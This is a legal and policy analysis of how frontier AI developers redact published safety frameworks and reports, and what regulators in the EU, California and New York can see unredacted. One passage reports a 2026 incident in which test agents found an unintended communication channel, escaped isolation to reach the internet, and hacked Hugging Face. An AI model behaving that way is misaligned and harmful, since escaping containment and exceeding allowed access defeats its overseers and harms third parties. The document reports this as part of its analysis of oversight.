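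The drafters did not explain these later cuts in their statement on the final chapter, which appears in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, beyond referring to "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". The law can explain why publication has to serve risk reduction, but not obviously why a company no longer has to weigh the public's interest when it removes commercial information.

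### Reactions from industry and civil society

Industry was still unhappy with the March draft. Boniface de Champris of CCIA, a technology lobby group, told Euronews (2025) that the draft's duties on copyright and transparency "would threaten trade secrets". The Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic (2025) welcomed the closer fit with the AI Act but also worried about trade secrets. Both complaints covered copyright and transparency in general, including documents for regulators and business customers, so they are weak evidence of what companies thought about public summaries.

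Critics on the other side thought the March draft had already conceded too much. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, objected in *EU AI Act* (2025) to "diminishing transparency requirements overall". The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a nonprofit, complained that the draft would require providers to disclose little more than contact details, according to its own summary of its comments. This complaint was mainly about the Transparency section, which covers a much larger group of models.

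Experts disagreed about the final version. CSET considered the rest of the chapter much more rigorous than industry practice, but thought the narrow publication duty significantly reduced public scrutiny. Henry Papadatos, who had given feedback on the Code, was more positive in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). He would have preferred full reports with dangerous information redacted, but saw the summaries as a significant improvement because several companies had published no safety framework and many model reports left out safety tests entirely.

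CSET's reading is closer to the Code's text than that of Papadatos, who says companies "must" publish and mentions neither the necessity condition nor the exemption. But the comparison with earlier practice is fair. The Code requires little of companies that already publish long reports, though it could make a real difference to companies that publish nothing.

Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* supported the Code overall and asked for guidance on when companies should release summaries and what the summaries should contain.

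### What signatories publish

It is unclear how many signatories have published a summary specifically for the Code, and not all of them are required to. The chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, but they warned that hundreds of models could exceed the computing threshold within a few years.

Summaries published under the Code are hard to count because the Code doesn't create a public register of them, and a signatory doesn't have to label a document as its Measure 10.2 summary or tell the AI Office where to find it. A signatory that has published nothing may be breaking its commitment, but it may also have judged publication unnecessary or used the exemption.

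The Code doesn't require a separate EU document. Its drafters noted in March 2025 that publishing redacted frameworks and reports was already common in the industry. A company can probably rely on its existing safety framework and the system card or model card (a developer's public report on a model) issued at release, but both need to cover the right risks. According to Papadatos, in July 2025 Anthropic's safety policy didn't address manipulation, and no company's framework fully covered the four risks that the Code always requires signatories to assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

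California's law has since increased the overlap. A large developer that publishes its framework and transparency reports under SB 53 has probably published most of what Measure 10.2 asks for. It may need to add harmful manipulation, which California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover. The EU measure matters more for a signatory below California's computing or revenue threshold, because that company may have no other duty to publish a safety framework.

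The AI Office doesn't appear to have issued guidance specifically on Measure 10.2, though the European Commission says the office may clarify concepts in the Code and will review the text at least every two years. The office also discusses how to apply the Code with signatories in a taskforce. The taskforce's third meeting, in March 2026, dealt with forecasting and harmful manipulation, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. The fourth, on 17 July, covered monitoring models after release, copyright, and clauses that let a company relax its rules because a competitor has released something unsafe. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) does not list public summaries among the topics.

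The European Commission has said that it will focus enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. An AI Office official who has the full Model Report can compare it with the company's public documents and ask why an important result is missing.

Independent evaluators may also publish weaknesses that a company left out of its own summary. Unless a model is similarly safe to an earlier one, signatories must give an adequate number of these evaluators free access to it after release, including a version with the fewest safeguards. A signatory can't retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, such as not misusing private data. The signatory can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when publishing the findings would materially increase the risk.

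## The duty to explain a redaction

A developer that redacts a published safety document in California or New York must tell readers what kind of information it removed and why. Section 22757.12(f)(2) of the California Legislature's act requires the developer to describe the "character and justification" of the redaction, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". Section 1421(5)(b) of the New York State Senate's bill repeats this duty almost word for word.

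### Character and justification

The character of a redaction is the kind of information the developer removed, such as test questions, a numerical threshold or a supplier's name. The justification is the reason for removing it. A notice can easily provide one without the other. "Removed for public safety" gives a reason, but readers can't tell whether the developer removed a recipe or a test result. "We removed a test result" identifies the kind of information but gives no reason for removing it.

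Neither act specifies how much reasoning a justification needs. A developer could argue that naming one of the five permitted grounds is enough, because the clause only requires it to "describe" the justification, and New York's lawmakers put "in detail" in the duty to publish a framework but not in this one. However, both acts also require a "justification" when a large developer materially changes its framework, where a one-word category would make little sense. Naming a ground also doesn't show that the redaction is necessary, as the acts require. California courts must construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, which favors a fuller explanation, but New York's act has no such instruction. A developer would be safer adding a sentence about the harm that publication would cause, though a court might accept less.

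The explanation has to appear in the published document itself, so a separate web page isn't enough. But the acts don't require a black bar where text was removed, or any indication of how much is missing, so a sentence in the introduction might satisfy them.

Both clauses refer to "the redaction" in the singular, which suggests that each redaction needs its own explanation. One notice should still be enough for 40 similar test questions, but one that covers a set of questions, a training method and a security flaw would probably be too vague to describe any of them.

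### What the limiting phrase allows

*New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, omits the phrase "to the extent permitted" from its summary of the duty. The phrase can matter a lot because it lets a developer shorten a notice if a full one would cause the harm that the redaction is meant to prevent.

A developer might redact the description of an unfixed flaw in the system that stores its model weights. If the notice mentioned "an unfixed flaw in our weight storage", attackers would know where to look. The developer could instead write that it removed security information that would help attackers. This notice is vague about the character of the redaction but still gives the justification. A developer could write a similarly vague notice if, as Hattingh suggests, the mere fact that it is pursuing a certain capability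 is a trade secret.

A developer can shorten the notice explaining a redaction only for the concerns that justify the redaction itself. If it redacts a passage for public safety, it can't keep the notice vague just to avoid embarrassment. It also has to disclose whatever it can without causing the harm the redaction is meant to prevent. This largely answers the Chamber of Progress's objection that explaining redactions could expose business strategies or vulnerabilities.

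In rare cases, a developer might be able to omit the notice entirely, for example if a court order forbids it to reveal that certain information exists. Federal agencies sometimes do something similar when they refuse to confirm or deny that they hold a record, which is called a Glomar response. But a developer can usually disclose a redaction without revealing anything harmful.

The main weakness of the limiting phrase is that readers can't tell when a developer has relied on it, because a notice that is vague for a good reason looks the same as one that is vague out of habit. A careful developer could say that describing the passage further would reveal it, but neither act requires this.

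### Three notices for one redaction

Suppose a transparency report concludes that a new model gives novices little help with biological weapons. In one trial, 60 novices planned a laboratory procedure, half of them with the model's help. The developer publishes the scores of both groups but redacts two paragraphs that contain the tasks and the best plans. It could mark the redaction in at least three ways. The first is a bare label:

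> [Redacted]

This redaction almost certainly breaks the law, because it includes neither the character of the missing material nor the justification for removing it, and the developer could easily describe the material without endangering anyone.

The second notice names a category and a legal ground:

> [Redacted: biological test materials, removed to protect public safety]

This probably satisfies both acts, although a strict court might want to know how publication would endanger the public. Readers can check whether the stated ground for redaction is permitted by law and suits this kind of material, but they can't tell whether the redacted text would change their view of the model.

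The third notice also covers the conclusion:

> We removed two paragraphs containing the tasks and the best plans because they would help someone carry out the procedure. Our conclusion depends partly on the removed text. Three outside biologists read the plans and judged that none would have worked.

This goes beyond what either act requires, since a developer doesn't have to explain how a redaction affects its conclusions, but it is much more useful to readers. They learn that the scores alone don't support the conclusion, which also rests on an expert judgment they can't check. They can ask who the biologists were and whether they all agreed, and a regulator would know which two paragraphs to request.

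The third notice also carries more legal risk. Both acts prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the developer could face a penalty if one of the biologists had in fact thought a plan would work. The acts protect reasonable statements made in good faith, but a cautious lawyer might still recommend the second notice. If lawmakers want notices like the third, they will probably have to require them.

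### Redacting and omitting

The duty to explain applies only to redactions. A transparency report needs to include only "summaries" of risk assessments, so a developer can often leave details out instead of redacting them. In the example, the developer could write that "in a trial with novices, the model provided little help" and leave out the scores, the tasks and the plans without having to explain the omission.

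The law treats a more open developer more strictly. A company that writes a detailed report and redacts two paragraphs has to explain the redaction and keep the full text for five years. Neither duty applies if the company writes one vague sentence instead, even though readers learn less from it.

Developers must summarize the assessments they carried out under their framework, so they can't omit one because it went badly. A summary can also be misleading. For example, it would be hard to defend saying that a model gave novices "little help" if those who used it scored three times as high as those who didn't, even if most of the users' plans failed.

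Omission is harder to justify in a framework. Both acts define a framework as a developer's "documented technical and organizational protocols", and a large developer must publish it and follow it. If its employees follow a longer internal version, the public version is arguably the same document with passages removed, and the developer should explain each removal. The developer could try to avoid explaining them by moving the details into separate manuals, but this would be riskier in New York because of the "in detail" requirement. Morrison Foerster overlooks that requirement when it calls the two states' frameworks identical.

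Both acts let a developer include its transparency report in a longer system card, which often contains more than the law requires. The duty to explain redactions is probably best read as covering the whole card, because the clause applies to documents and not just to their compulsory parts. Readers also can't be expected to know which paragraphs are voluntary. A developer could still argue that it didn't publish the extra material "to comply" with the act and so doesn't have to explain redactions in it.

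Signatories of the EU Code of Practice don't have to mark removals from their public summaries or explain them to readers. Europeans will still see the redaction notices that California requires if a company uses its California transparency report as its EU summary.

### The Vaughn index

American freedom-of-information law offers a stricter model. In the early 1970s, law professor Robert Vaughn asked the federal Civil Service Commission for its evaluations of how agencies managed their staff. The Commission refused, giving only general reasons. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), a federal appeals court pointed out that only the government knew what the documents contained, so Vaughn could not effectively argue against its claims. The court required an itemized list that linked each withheld passage to a specific exemption and the reasons for it. Courts now commonly require such a list, called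 a Vaughn index, when someone sues an agency for withholding records.

A Vaughn index for the invented transparency report might look like this, with two more redactions added:

| Passage | What it contains | Ground | Harm from publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 4.2, two paragraphs | Tasks and best plans from the novice trial | Public safety | Would help someone carry out the procedure |
| Section 4.5, one number | Computing power used to prepare the model for testing | Trade secret | Competitors could estimate the cost of an unpublished method |
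| Section 6.1, one sentence | Security information | Cybersecurity | Would help attackers; a fuller description would too |

An index like this would show readers the number, location and length of the redactions, which the state laws don't clearly require companies to disclose. It would also make excessive claims easier to spot, and a company that had to write a separate reason for each of 50 trade secrets might decide that some weren't worth claiming.

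The paperwork would probably be a small burden for a developer, because a safety report is one document and the developer must already have a ground for each redaction. An agency answering a freedom-of-information request, by comparison, may have to index thousands of pages. Security is a more serious concern, because even a careful description can give something away, and several together can reveal more than any one of them. In a freedom-of-information case, the judge can deal with this by reading the redacted passages or a more detailed explanation in private. The public can't, so a published index would have to be vaguest about the most sensitive redactions, and nobody independent would have checked it.

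Requiring an index could also backfire, because a developer that had to itemize every redaction in a transparency report might find it easier to leave the information out. The requirement would work better for New York's frameworks, where the developer has less freedom to omit detail.

Lawmakers could also borrow a simpler rule from the federal Freedom of Information Act. It normally requires agencies to show how much they deleted and which exemption they relied on, at the place of the deletion if technically feasible. Under a similar rule, a developer would add a short label to each redaction, which would provide much of the benefit of an index with less work.

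### Guidance from the states

Neither California's Attorney General nor the DFS office appears to have published guidance on what a redaction notice must contain. The Attorney General did issue two legal advisories for AI companies in January 2025, which National Law Review's *California AG Issues AI-Related Legal Guidelines for Developers and Healthcare Entities* (2025) summarized, but that was eight months before Newsom signed SB 53.

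Since then, the California Attorney General's Office has concentrated on investigations. It announced a subpoena to OpenAI and said it was monitoring the industry's compliance with California law more broadly (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). That allegation is about how the company handled its models, so the case may not clarify how to word a redaction notice.

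The new DFS office got its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), but it has more power to settle the question than any California agency. Section 1429 of the RAISE Act lets it write rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so it could probably set a standard form for notices or require an index. SB 53 lets OES write regulations only to allow developers to meet their incident-reporting duties by following equivalent federal rules. A binding standard for redaction notices in California would probably have to come from the Legislature or a court.

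## What regulators can see without redactions

Regulators may be able to read passages that developers redact for the public. In the EU, companies that sign the Code of Practice routinely give the AI Office their full safety documents. California and New York receive incident reports and internal-use summaries, but neither state's act entitles officials to read what a developer has redacted from its published documents. A state would probably need a subpoena from its attorney general to see that text.

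### Frameworks and Model Reports in the EU

Under Measure 1.4 of the Code, which Samwald and colleagues drafted, a signatory gives the AI Office "(unredacted) access" to its Framework, and to every update, within five business days of confirming it. A signatory confirms a Framework when it has all the approvals its own governance rules require. It must do this at least two weeks before releasing the model, so the AI Office should have the full text at least about a week before release. Each update comes with a changelog that explains what changed and why.

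Measure 1.4 has no exceptions, even for trade secrets, but it covers only the Framework. At least once a year, a signatory must also assess whether its Framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it, and record any lapses and the reasons for them. Officials would probably learn more from this assessment than from the Framework, but the measure doesn't require the company to send it, so the AI Office would have to ask for it.

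Measure 7.7 requires a signatory to give the AI Office access to the full Model Report by the time it places the model on the market, through either a public link or a secure channel that the AI Office chooses. The signatory can wait until release day, so officials may have no time to read the report before the public starts using the model. Even with more time, they couldn't veto the release, because the Code doesn't require their approval.

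A signatory can redact a Model Report only if a national security law, European or otherwise, requires it to. For example, an American company might have used classified information to test whether its model could help someone design a nuclear weapon, and US law might forbid it to show the results to European officials. A company can't withhold a result from the AI Office just because it thinks sharing it would be unwise. The state laws, by contrast, let a developer rely on its own view of what national security requires when it redacts a public document.

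The company can also deliver the Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must still send an interim report without delay, explaining why it accepted the model's risks and describing any wider changes in risk, such as those caused by a much more efficient training method. The interim report doesn't have to include the test results, so for up to three weeks after release, officials could have the company's argument for the model's safety but not most of the evidence behind it.

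The AI Office may also receive an updated Model Report after customers have started using the changed model. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its earlier reasoning, it must finish updating the report before it offers the new version to customers, but it then has five business days from confirming the update to share it with the AI Office.

Even an unredacted Model Report can omit information. The company includes outside evaluators' reports only as far as confidentiality allows, so it could withhold a report from the AI Office because of a contract with the evaluator, though it could not do so to protect its own trade secrets.

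### Incident reports and stored records

Measure 9.2 lists nine things that a signatory must tell the AI Office, and in some cases national authorities, about a serious incident. The signatory may redact the report only as far as other EU law requires. Data protection rules, for example, might require it to remove a victim's medical details. Measure 9.2 makes no exception for American national security law, unlike the rule for Model Reports.

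The information arrives in stages. The initial report covers the first seven items: the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and anything it recommends that the authorities do. The deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, or has reasonable grounds to suspect it:

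- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must include an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed, and any related pattern the company has noticed, such as a series of near misses. The company should include these last two items in an earlier update if it has them, but they aren't due until the final report. Officials should therefore learn what happened quickly, but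 may wait months for an analysis of the cause.

Measure 10.1 covers records that the AI Office receives only if it asks. These include detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, how the company builds the model into products, the safety tests and their results, and the safeguards. The company must keep these records for at least ten years after releasing the model. It must also keep track of its key decisions about risk and its reasons for choosing its methods, but it need not compile this information until the AI Office asks for it. The ten-year rule appears before this second requirement in the text, so the rule may not apply to this information.

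In the hypothetical novice trial from the previous section, the developer redacted the tasks and the best plans. The AI Office would receive a Model Report containing the scores, the method and random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. If the samples raised doubts, it could ask for the detailed records of the trial under Measure 10.1.

### Demands under Articles 91 and 92

The Code binds only its signatories. Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act give the Commission powers over every provider of a general-purpose AI model, including companies such as Meta that refused to sign.

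Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation that the Act requires a provider to keep, and any other information it needs to assess whether the provider is complying. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. A provider that ignores the request, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine. The AI Office can first hold a less formal "structured dialogue" with the provider. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts, which advises the AI Office, can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its work.

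Article 91 makes no exception for trade secrets. A provider can object that the Commission doesn't need a particular document to assess compliance, but not simply that the document is commercially valuable. The Commission can therefore demand some documents that it wouldn't receive under the Code, such as an evaluator's report that a signatory left out of its Model Report because of a confidentiality agreement.

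Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model after consulting the board of member-state representatives that helps to apply the Act. It can do so if the information it obtained under Article 91 isn't enough to assess compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests, and can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

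Testing the model is valuable because even an unredacted document can be wrong. If a company reports that its filter missed 3 percent of dangerous requests, an official with access to the model can check whether the company's testers were competent. The AI Office needs enough skilled staff or outside experts to do this well.

The main difference between signatories and other companies is that signatories send the Commission their Frameworks and Model Reports without being asked. Companies that haven't signed must still report serious incidents, but the Commission normally has to request their documentation, so it has to know what to look for. In its July 2025 guidelines for providers, the Commission warns companies outside the Code that they may receive more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will understand less about how they comply.

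### Five-year retention in California and New York

Both states require a developer that redacts a published document to "retain the unredacted information for five years". Neither state's redaction clause gives officials a right to see that information.

The rest of the two acts doesn't provide one either. California's statute requires developers to send OES only incident reports and internal-use summaries. Its penalty section punishes a large developer that fails to "transmit a compliant document", but only if the act requires the developer to transmit that document. New York's rewritten RAISE Act has the same structure. Large developers must also name contacts for state inquiries in their ownership statements. This shows that lawmakers expected officials to ask questions, but the act doesn't expressly require developers to answer them.

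A court would probably conclude that lawmakers deliberately left out a right of access. The first version of New York's RAISE Act included one, and so did SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. A state could argue that the retention duty implies such a right, since there is little point in making a company keep a document that nobody can read. But the duty has another obvious purpose, preserving evidence in case of an investigation or lawsuit.

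Neither act states when the five-year retention period begins. The most natural reading is that it starts when the developer publishes the redacted document, so a developer that published a redacted transparency report in January 2026 could delete the original passages in January 2031, even if customers were still using the model. The rule also doesn't require a developer to keep a test score that it left out of a summary. Neither penalty section mentions a failure to retain information, so it is uncertain whether a state could fine a developer for deleting the redacted text early.

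### Incident reports and internal-use summaries

The documents the states receive are shorter than their EU equivalents. A critical safety incident report has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. Neither state requires a root cause analysis, a description of the inputs and outputs, or a final report. A developer that learns more "may" file an amended report but doesn't have to.

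The redaction clauses don't apply to these filings, but with an incident report this short, a developer may have no trade secrets to remove.

States receive summaries of internal use that the public doesn't get at all. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, points out that developers often run more advanced models internally than they release, sometimes with fewer safeguards, and gives an example from July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of a group of AI agents, most of which ran on an unreleased research model, and had turned off the safeguards that would normally block dangerous cyber activity. The agents were supposed to stay isolated from one another, but they found an unintended way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet, and hacked into the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

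Since the model was unreleased, no transparency report would have disclosed this risk. It's also unclear whether an event like this counts as a critical safety incident. Without serious harm, it would qualify only as deception of the developer, and using an unintended communication channel may not meet that test. A state might therefore learn of such a risk only from an internal-use summary, and only if the developer had assessed the risk and chosen to include it. Neither act specifies how long or detailed the summary must be.

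The two states also differ in which officials can see the filings. OES and California's Attorney General may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. The California clause doesn't mention internal-use summaries, so those may go no further than OES. New York's DFS office may send both kinds of document to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. Narayan proposes that New York share the reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already have. This wouldn't require a new law.

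### Subpoenas from the attorneys general

An attorney general who suspects that a developer has broken the law can investigate, and the retained text would be important evidence.

Sections 11180 to 11191 of California's Government Code let the head of a state department, including the Attorney General, inspect records and issue subpoenas when investigating matters within the department's jurisdiction. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, so a possible violation should fall within the office's jurisdiction. The state's supreme court held in *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961) that an agency can investigate just to assure itself that a company is obeying the law. The Attorney General therefore doesn't need proof that a redaction is improper before demanding the redacted text. The demand must be reasonably specific and relevant, and if the company refuses, the Attorney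 General must ask a court to enforce it.

Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets the Attorney General issue subpoenas when investigating repeated or persistent illegality in a business. New York courts usually want some factual basis for the inquiry, so a subpoena based only on an unexplained redaction might be harder to defend. The RAISE Act leaves this power in place, because under section 1424 its duties don't limit rights or remedies under existing law.

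With a subpoena, the Attorney General could also demand documents that a right to read the redacted text wouldn't provide, such as the full risk assessment behind a published summary or emails in which employees discussed whether to redact a bad result. But the retention rule doesn't cover those documents, so the developer may have lawfully deleted them before the investigation began.

The bigger weakness of subpoenas is that officials must first decide to investigate. They usually do so because they already suspect a problem, and the published document may give them little reason to. A routine filing can reveal problems that nobody suspected. Companies also tend to treat a subpoena as the start of a legal fight, so an attorney general is unlikely to send one every time a developer redacts a paragraph. California's Attorney General, for example, subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a larger investigation.

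### The access right that New York dropped

The first version of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required a large developer to write a "safety and security protocol", the equivalent of a framework, and publish it "with appropriate redactions". The developer then had to send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. On request, it also had to give them access to the protocol "with redactions only to the extent required by federal law".

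The public and official copies therefore followed different rules. In the public copy, a developer could redact information when necessary for any of five reasons:

- to protect public safety, as far as the developer could reasonably predict the risks;
- to protect trade secrets;
- to avoid releasing confidential information, as state or federal law required;
- to protect the privacy of employees or customers;
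- to avoid releasing information that state or federal law otherwise controlled.

Developers could redact the copy for officials only where federal law required it. A developer could hide its testing method from competitors as a trade secret, but the Attorney General could still read about it.

Unlike the current act, the first version had no separate ground for cybersecurity or national security, so a developer that wanted to hide how it protected its model weights would have had to rely on public safety or trade secrecy. It did have a ground for privacy, which the current act covers only where another law requires confidentiality. It also defined trade secrets in terms close to California's, whereas the current act leaves the definition to New York's courts.

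The developer had to keep the full protocol for as long as it deployed the model, plus five years. For the same period, it had to keep records of its tests and results that were detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. However, the access right covered only the protocol. Officials could have read how the developer planned to test its models, but they might still have needed a subpoena to see the results.

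An earlier draft of the bill, which the New York State Assembly considered in March 2025, would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and give the auditor any unredacted material needed for the work. The Attorney General could have requested the unredacted audit report as well as the unredacted protocol. The version that the Legislature passed did not include the audit.

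Governor Hochul approved the first version on 19 December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers pass agreed amendments, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In her approval memorandum, she complained that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments followed the model of California's law, which had no access right, so they removed New York's.

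The access right was more likely dropped because the negotiators wanted the two states' laws to match than because of Hochul's complaint. It was among the more specific parts of the bill, since it named the document, the officials and the only permitted reason for redactions. It would also have added little work for developers, who had to keep the full protocol anyway. *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI* (Edwards, 2026) calls the result a watered-down law and notes that the original also banned developers from releasing unsafe models.

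The rewrite improved transparency in other ways. The current act requires developers to explain their redactions, publish a transparency report for each model and send the state internal-use summaries, none of which the first version required. The public gained information, but officials lost access to the full protocol. Lawmakers could have added the new requirements without removing that access.

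### Section 1429 and other ways to restore access

Section 1429 of the current act could restore much of what New York gave up. It lets the DFS office consider extra requirements, including information after a critical safety incident and "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office".

The section doesn't specify whether the office should receive the full framework or the redacted one. The full version is the more sensible reading, because the redacted one is already on the developer's website and sending the office a copy would achieve almost nothing. The redaction clause wouldn't prevent a confidential filing, but the act's public-records exemption lists only incident reports and internal-use assessments. A company might reasonably resist sending its full framework until the office explained how it would keep the document secret.

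The DFS office doesn't appear to have proposed such a rule by early December 2026. It had more immediate work, including opening its registration portal on 10 November. That day, Hochul launched a research center at the state university's Binghamton campus that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the office review companies' safety frameworks, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Without a new rule or the companies' cooperation, the reviewers will have to use the same redacted documents as everyone else.

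New York may change the law again. A proposal known as RAISE Act 2.0 would give regulators more authority to scrutinize how companies develop models and would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

California is moving in a similar direction. In September 2026 it adopted what the Governor's office called the country's first standards for independent audits and assessments of AI (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, 2026). The same month, Newsom ordered an expert panel to consider independent audits and an emergency shutoff for AI models (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). Audits would give outsiders a reason to read the full documents, but lawmakers would still have to decide whether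 the state could read them too.

### Auditors in Illinois and federal evaluators

Illinois's SB 315 will require yearly independent audits starting in 2028. An auditor can't tell whether a company followed its framework without reading the parts the company redacted, so the audit should give at least one outsider a reason to read the full text every year, even if no one suspects a violation.

An auditor is not a regulator, though, and the public gets a redacted copy of the auditor's report, so readers could find redactions in both the report and the document it audits. They would still benefit from the auditor's overall conclusion, provided the auditor is competent and doesn't depend too heavily on the company for future work. The audit could also help readers in California and New York, because large developers will probably use much the same framework in all three states.

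Congress is considering more direct access, but none of the main proposals had become law by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of advanced models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could presumably see much more than a company chooses to write down. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, a decision a regulator could hardly make well from a redacted report. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also let the government block dangerous models, but it would not set binding federal safety standards. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

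### Who sees what, and when

The New York rows apply from 1 January 2027.

| Who | What they can see | When | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | A signatory's full Framework and updates | Within 5 business days of confirmation | No redactions |
| EU AI Office | A signatory's full Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Redactions only if national security law requires them |
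| EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | A signatory's serious incident reports | First report within 2 to 15 days; final report within 60 days of resolution | Redactions only as other EU law requires |
| EU AI Office | A signatory's detailed records on the model, tests and safeguards | On request, for at least 10 years after release | None stated |
| European Commission | Any provider's documents, and access to its model for testing | On formal request | Must be necessary to assess compliance or, for testing, to investigate a systemic risk |
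| California OES | Critical safety incident reports; internal-use summaries | Within 15 days; normally every 3 months | Short reports and summaries only |
| New York DFS office | Critical safety incident reports; internal-use summaries | Within 72 hours; normally every 3 months | As in California; a future rule could add frameworks |
| California and New York attorneys general | Redacted passages and other evidence | By subpoena during an investigation | Developers must keep redacted text for only 5 years |
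| Independent auditors in Illinois | What they need to check compliance | Yearly from 2028 | The public gets a redacted report |

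## How regulators must protect what they hold

Once a developer gives a regulator an unredacted document, a hacker could steal it, an official could leak it, or a journalist could request it under a freedom-of-information law. The EU protects these documents mainly through a general duty of confidentiality, while California and New York rely mainly on exemptions from their public-records laws.

### Whom and what Article 78 covers

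Article 78 of the EU AI Act imposes a duty to respect the confidentiality of information learned on the job. It applies to the Commission, the national authorities that supervise AI products, the bodies that certify those products, and "any other natural or legal person involved in the application" of the Act. The last group should include the scientific panel that advises the AI Office and any expert the Commission appoints to test a model. It probably excludes an evaluator who works for the developer, because that evaluator isn't applying the Act and owes secrecy only under a contract. Commission officials also have an older duty of professional secrecy under Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, and that duty continues after they leave their jobs.

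Paragraph 1 lists five interests that officials must protect in particular:

- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code, except where EU trade secrets law permits disclosure, for example to expose wrongdoing;
- the effective implementation of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits;
- public and national security;
- criminal and administrative proceedings;
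- classified information.

The commercial category is much wider than the "trade secrets" that developers may redact in California and New York. This breadth does less harm here because it limits what officials may reveal, not what they may read. Some of the other interests protect the regulator more than the developer. For example, if the AI Office plans to test a model's filter without warning, it can keep the plan from the company. According to the European Commission's *Recital 167*, the purpose of the duty is "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities.

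Article 78 protects trade secrets only once officials have the information, so it gives developers no right to redact anything. A company can't cite it to black out the training method in its Model Report, for example. Officials' duty of confidentiality weakens the case for withholding information, because a trade secret can stay secret after a regulator has read it.

Paragraph 2 gives developers an argument against some requests, because authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess risks and exercise their powers. If the AI Office wanted to know whether a filter worked, it could ask for the test results, but it would struggle to justify asking for the source code of an unrelated product. The developer would have to challenge the request itself rather than redact its answer. The limit also doesn't cover documents that signatories of the Code send without a request.

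### Security, deletion and sharing

Paragraph 2 also requires "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures", without naming a standard. This duty is very important for the AI Office, which may hold detailed accounts of the safeguards of most leading Western developers and of the weaknesses in those safeguards. A thief who broke into the AI Office could get these documents for many companies instead of just one.

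Authorities must delete data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. That point is hard to determine for a Model Report, because officials might need an old one years later to check a company's claim that its new model is similarly safe to the earlier one.

Article 78 sets no penalty for officials who break these rules. However, the EU treaties require the Union to compensate people for damage that its institutions cause. In *Adams v Commission* (1985), the Court of Justice held the Commission liable for a breach of confidence because it had given the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche documents that helped it identify the employee who had reported its anticompetitive practices. The court made the Commission pay only half of the employee's losses because he had also been careless.

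The remaining paragraphs deal with passing information on. Paragraph 3 is mainly about AI systems that police, border, immigration and asylum authorities use. If a national authority shared information about such a system in confidence, and disclosing it would endanger public or national security, anyone who wants to disclose it must first consult that authority and the agency that uses the system. The paragraph does not give the developer of a general-purpose model a right to be consulted.

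Paragraph 4 is more important for these models. It preserves authorities' powers and duties under other rules to exchange information and issue warnings, and any duty to give evidence under criminal law. Suppose a Model Report shows that a new model can find flaws in the software that runs power stations. The confidentiality duty wouldn't stop the Commission from alerting national cybersecurity agencies, if it had the power to do so. It could usually warn them without forwarding the report.

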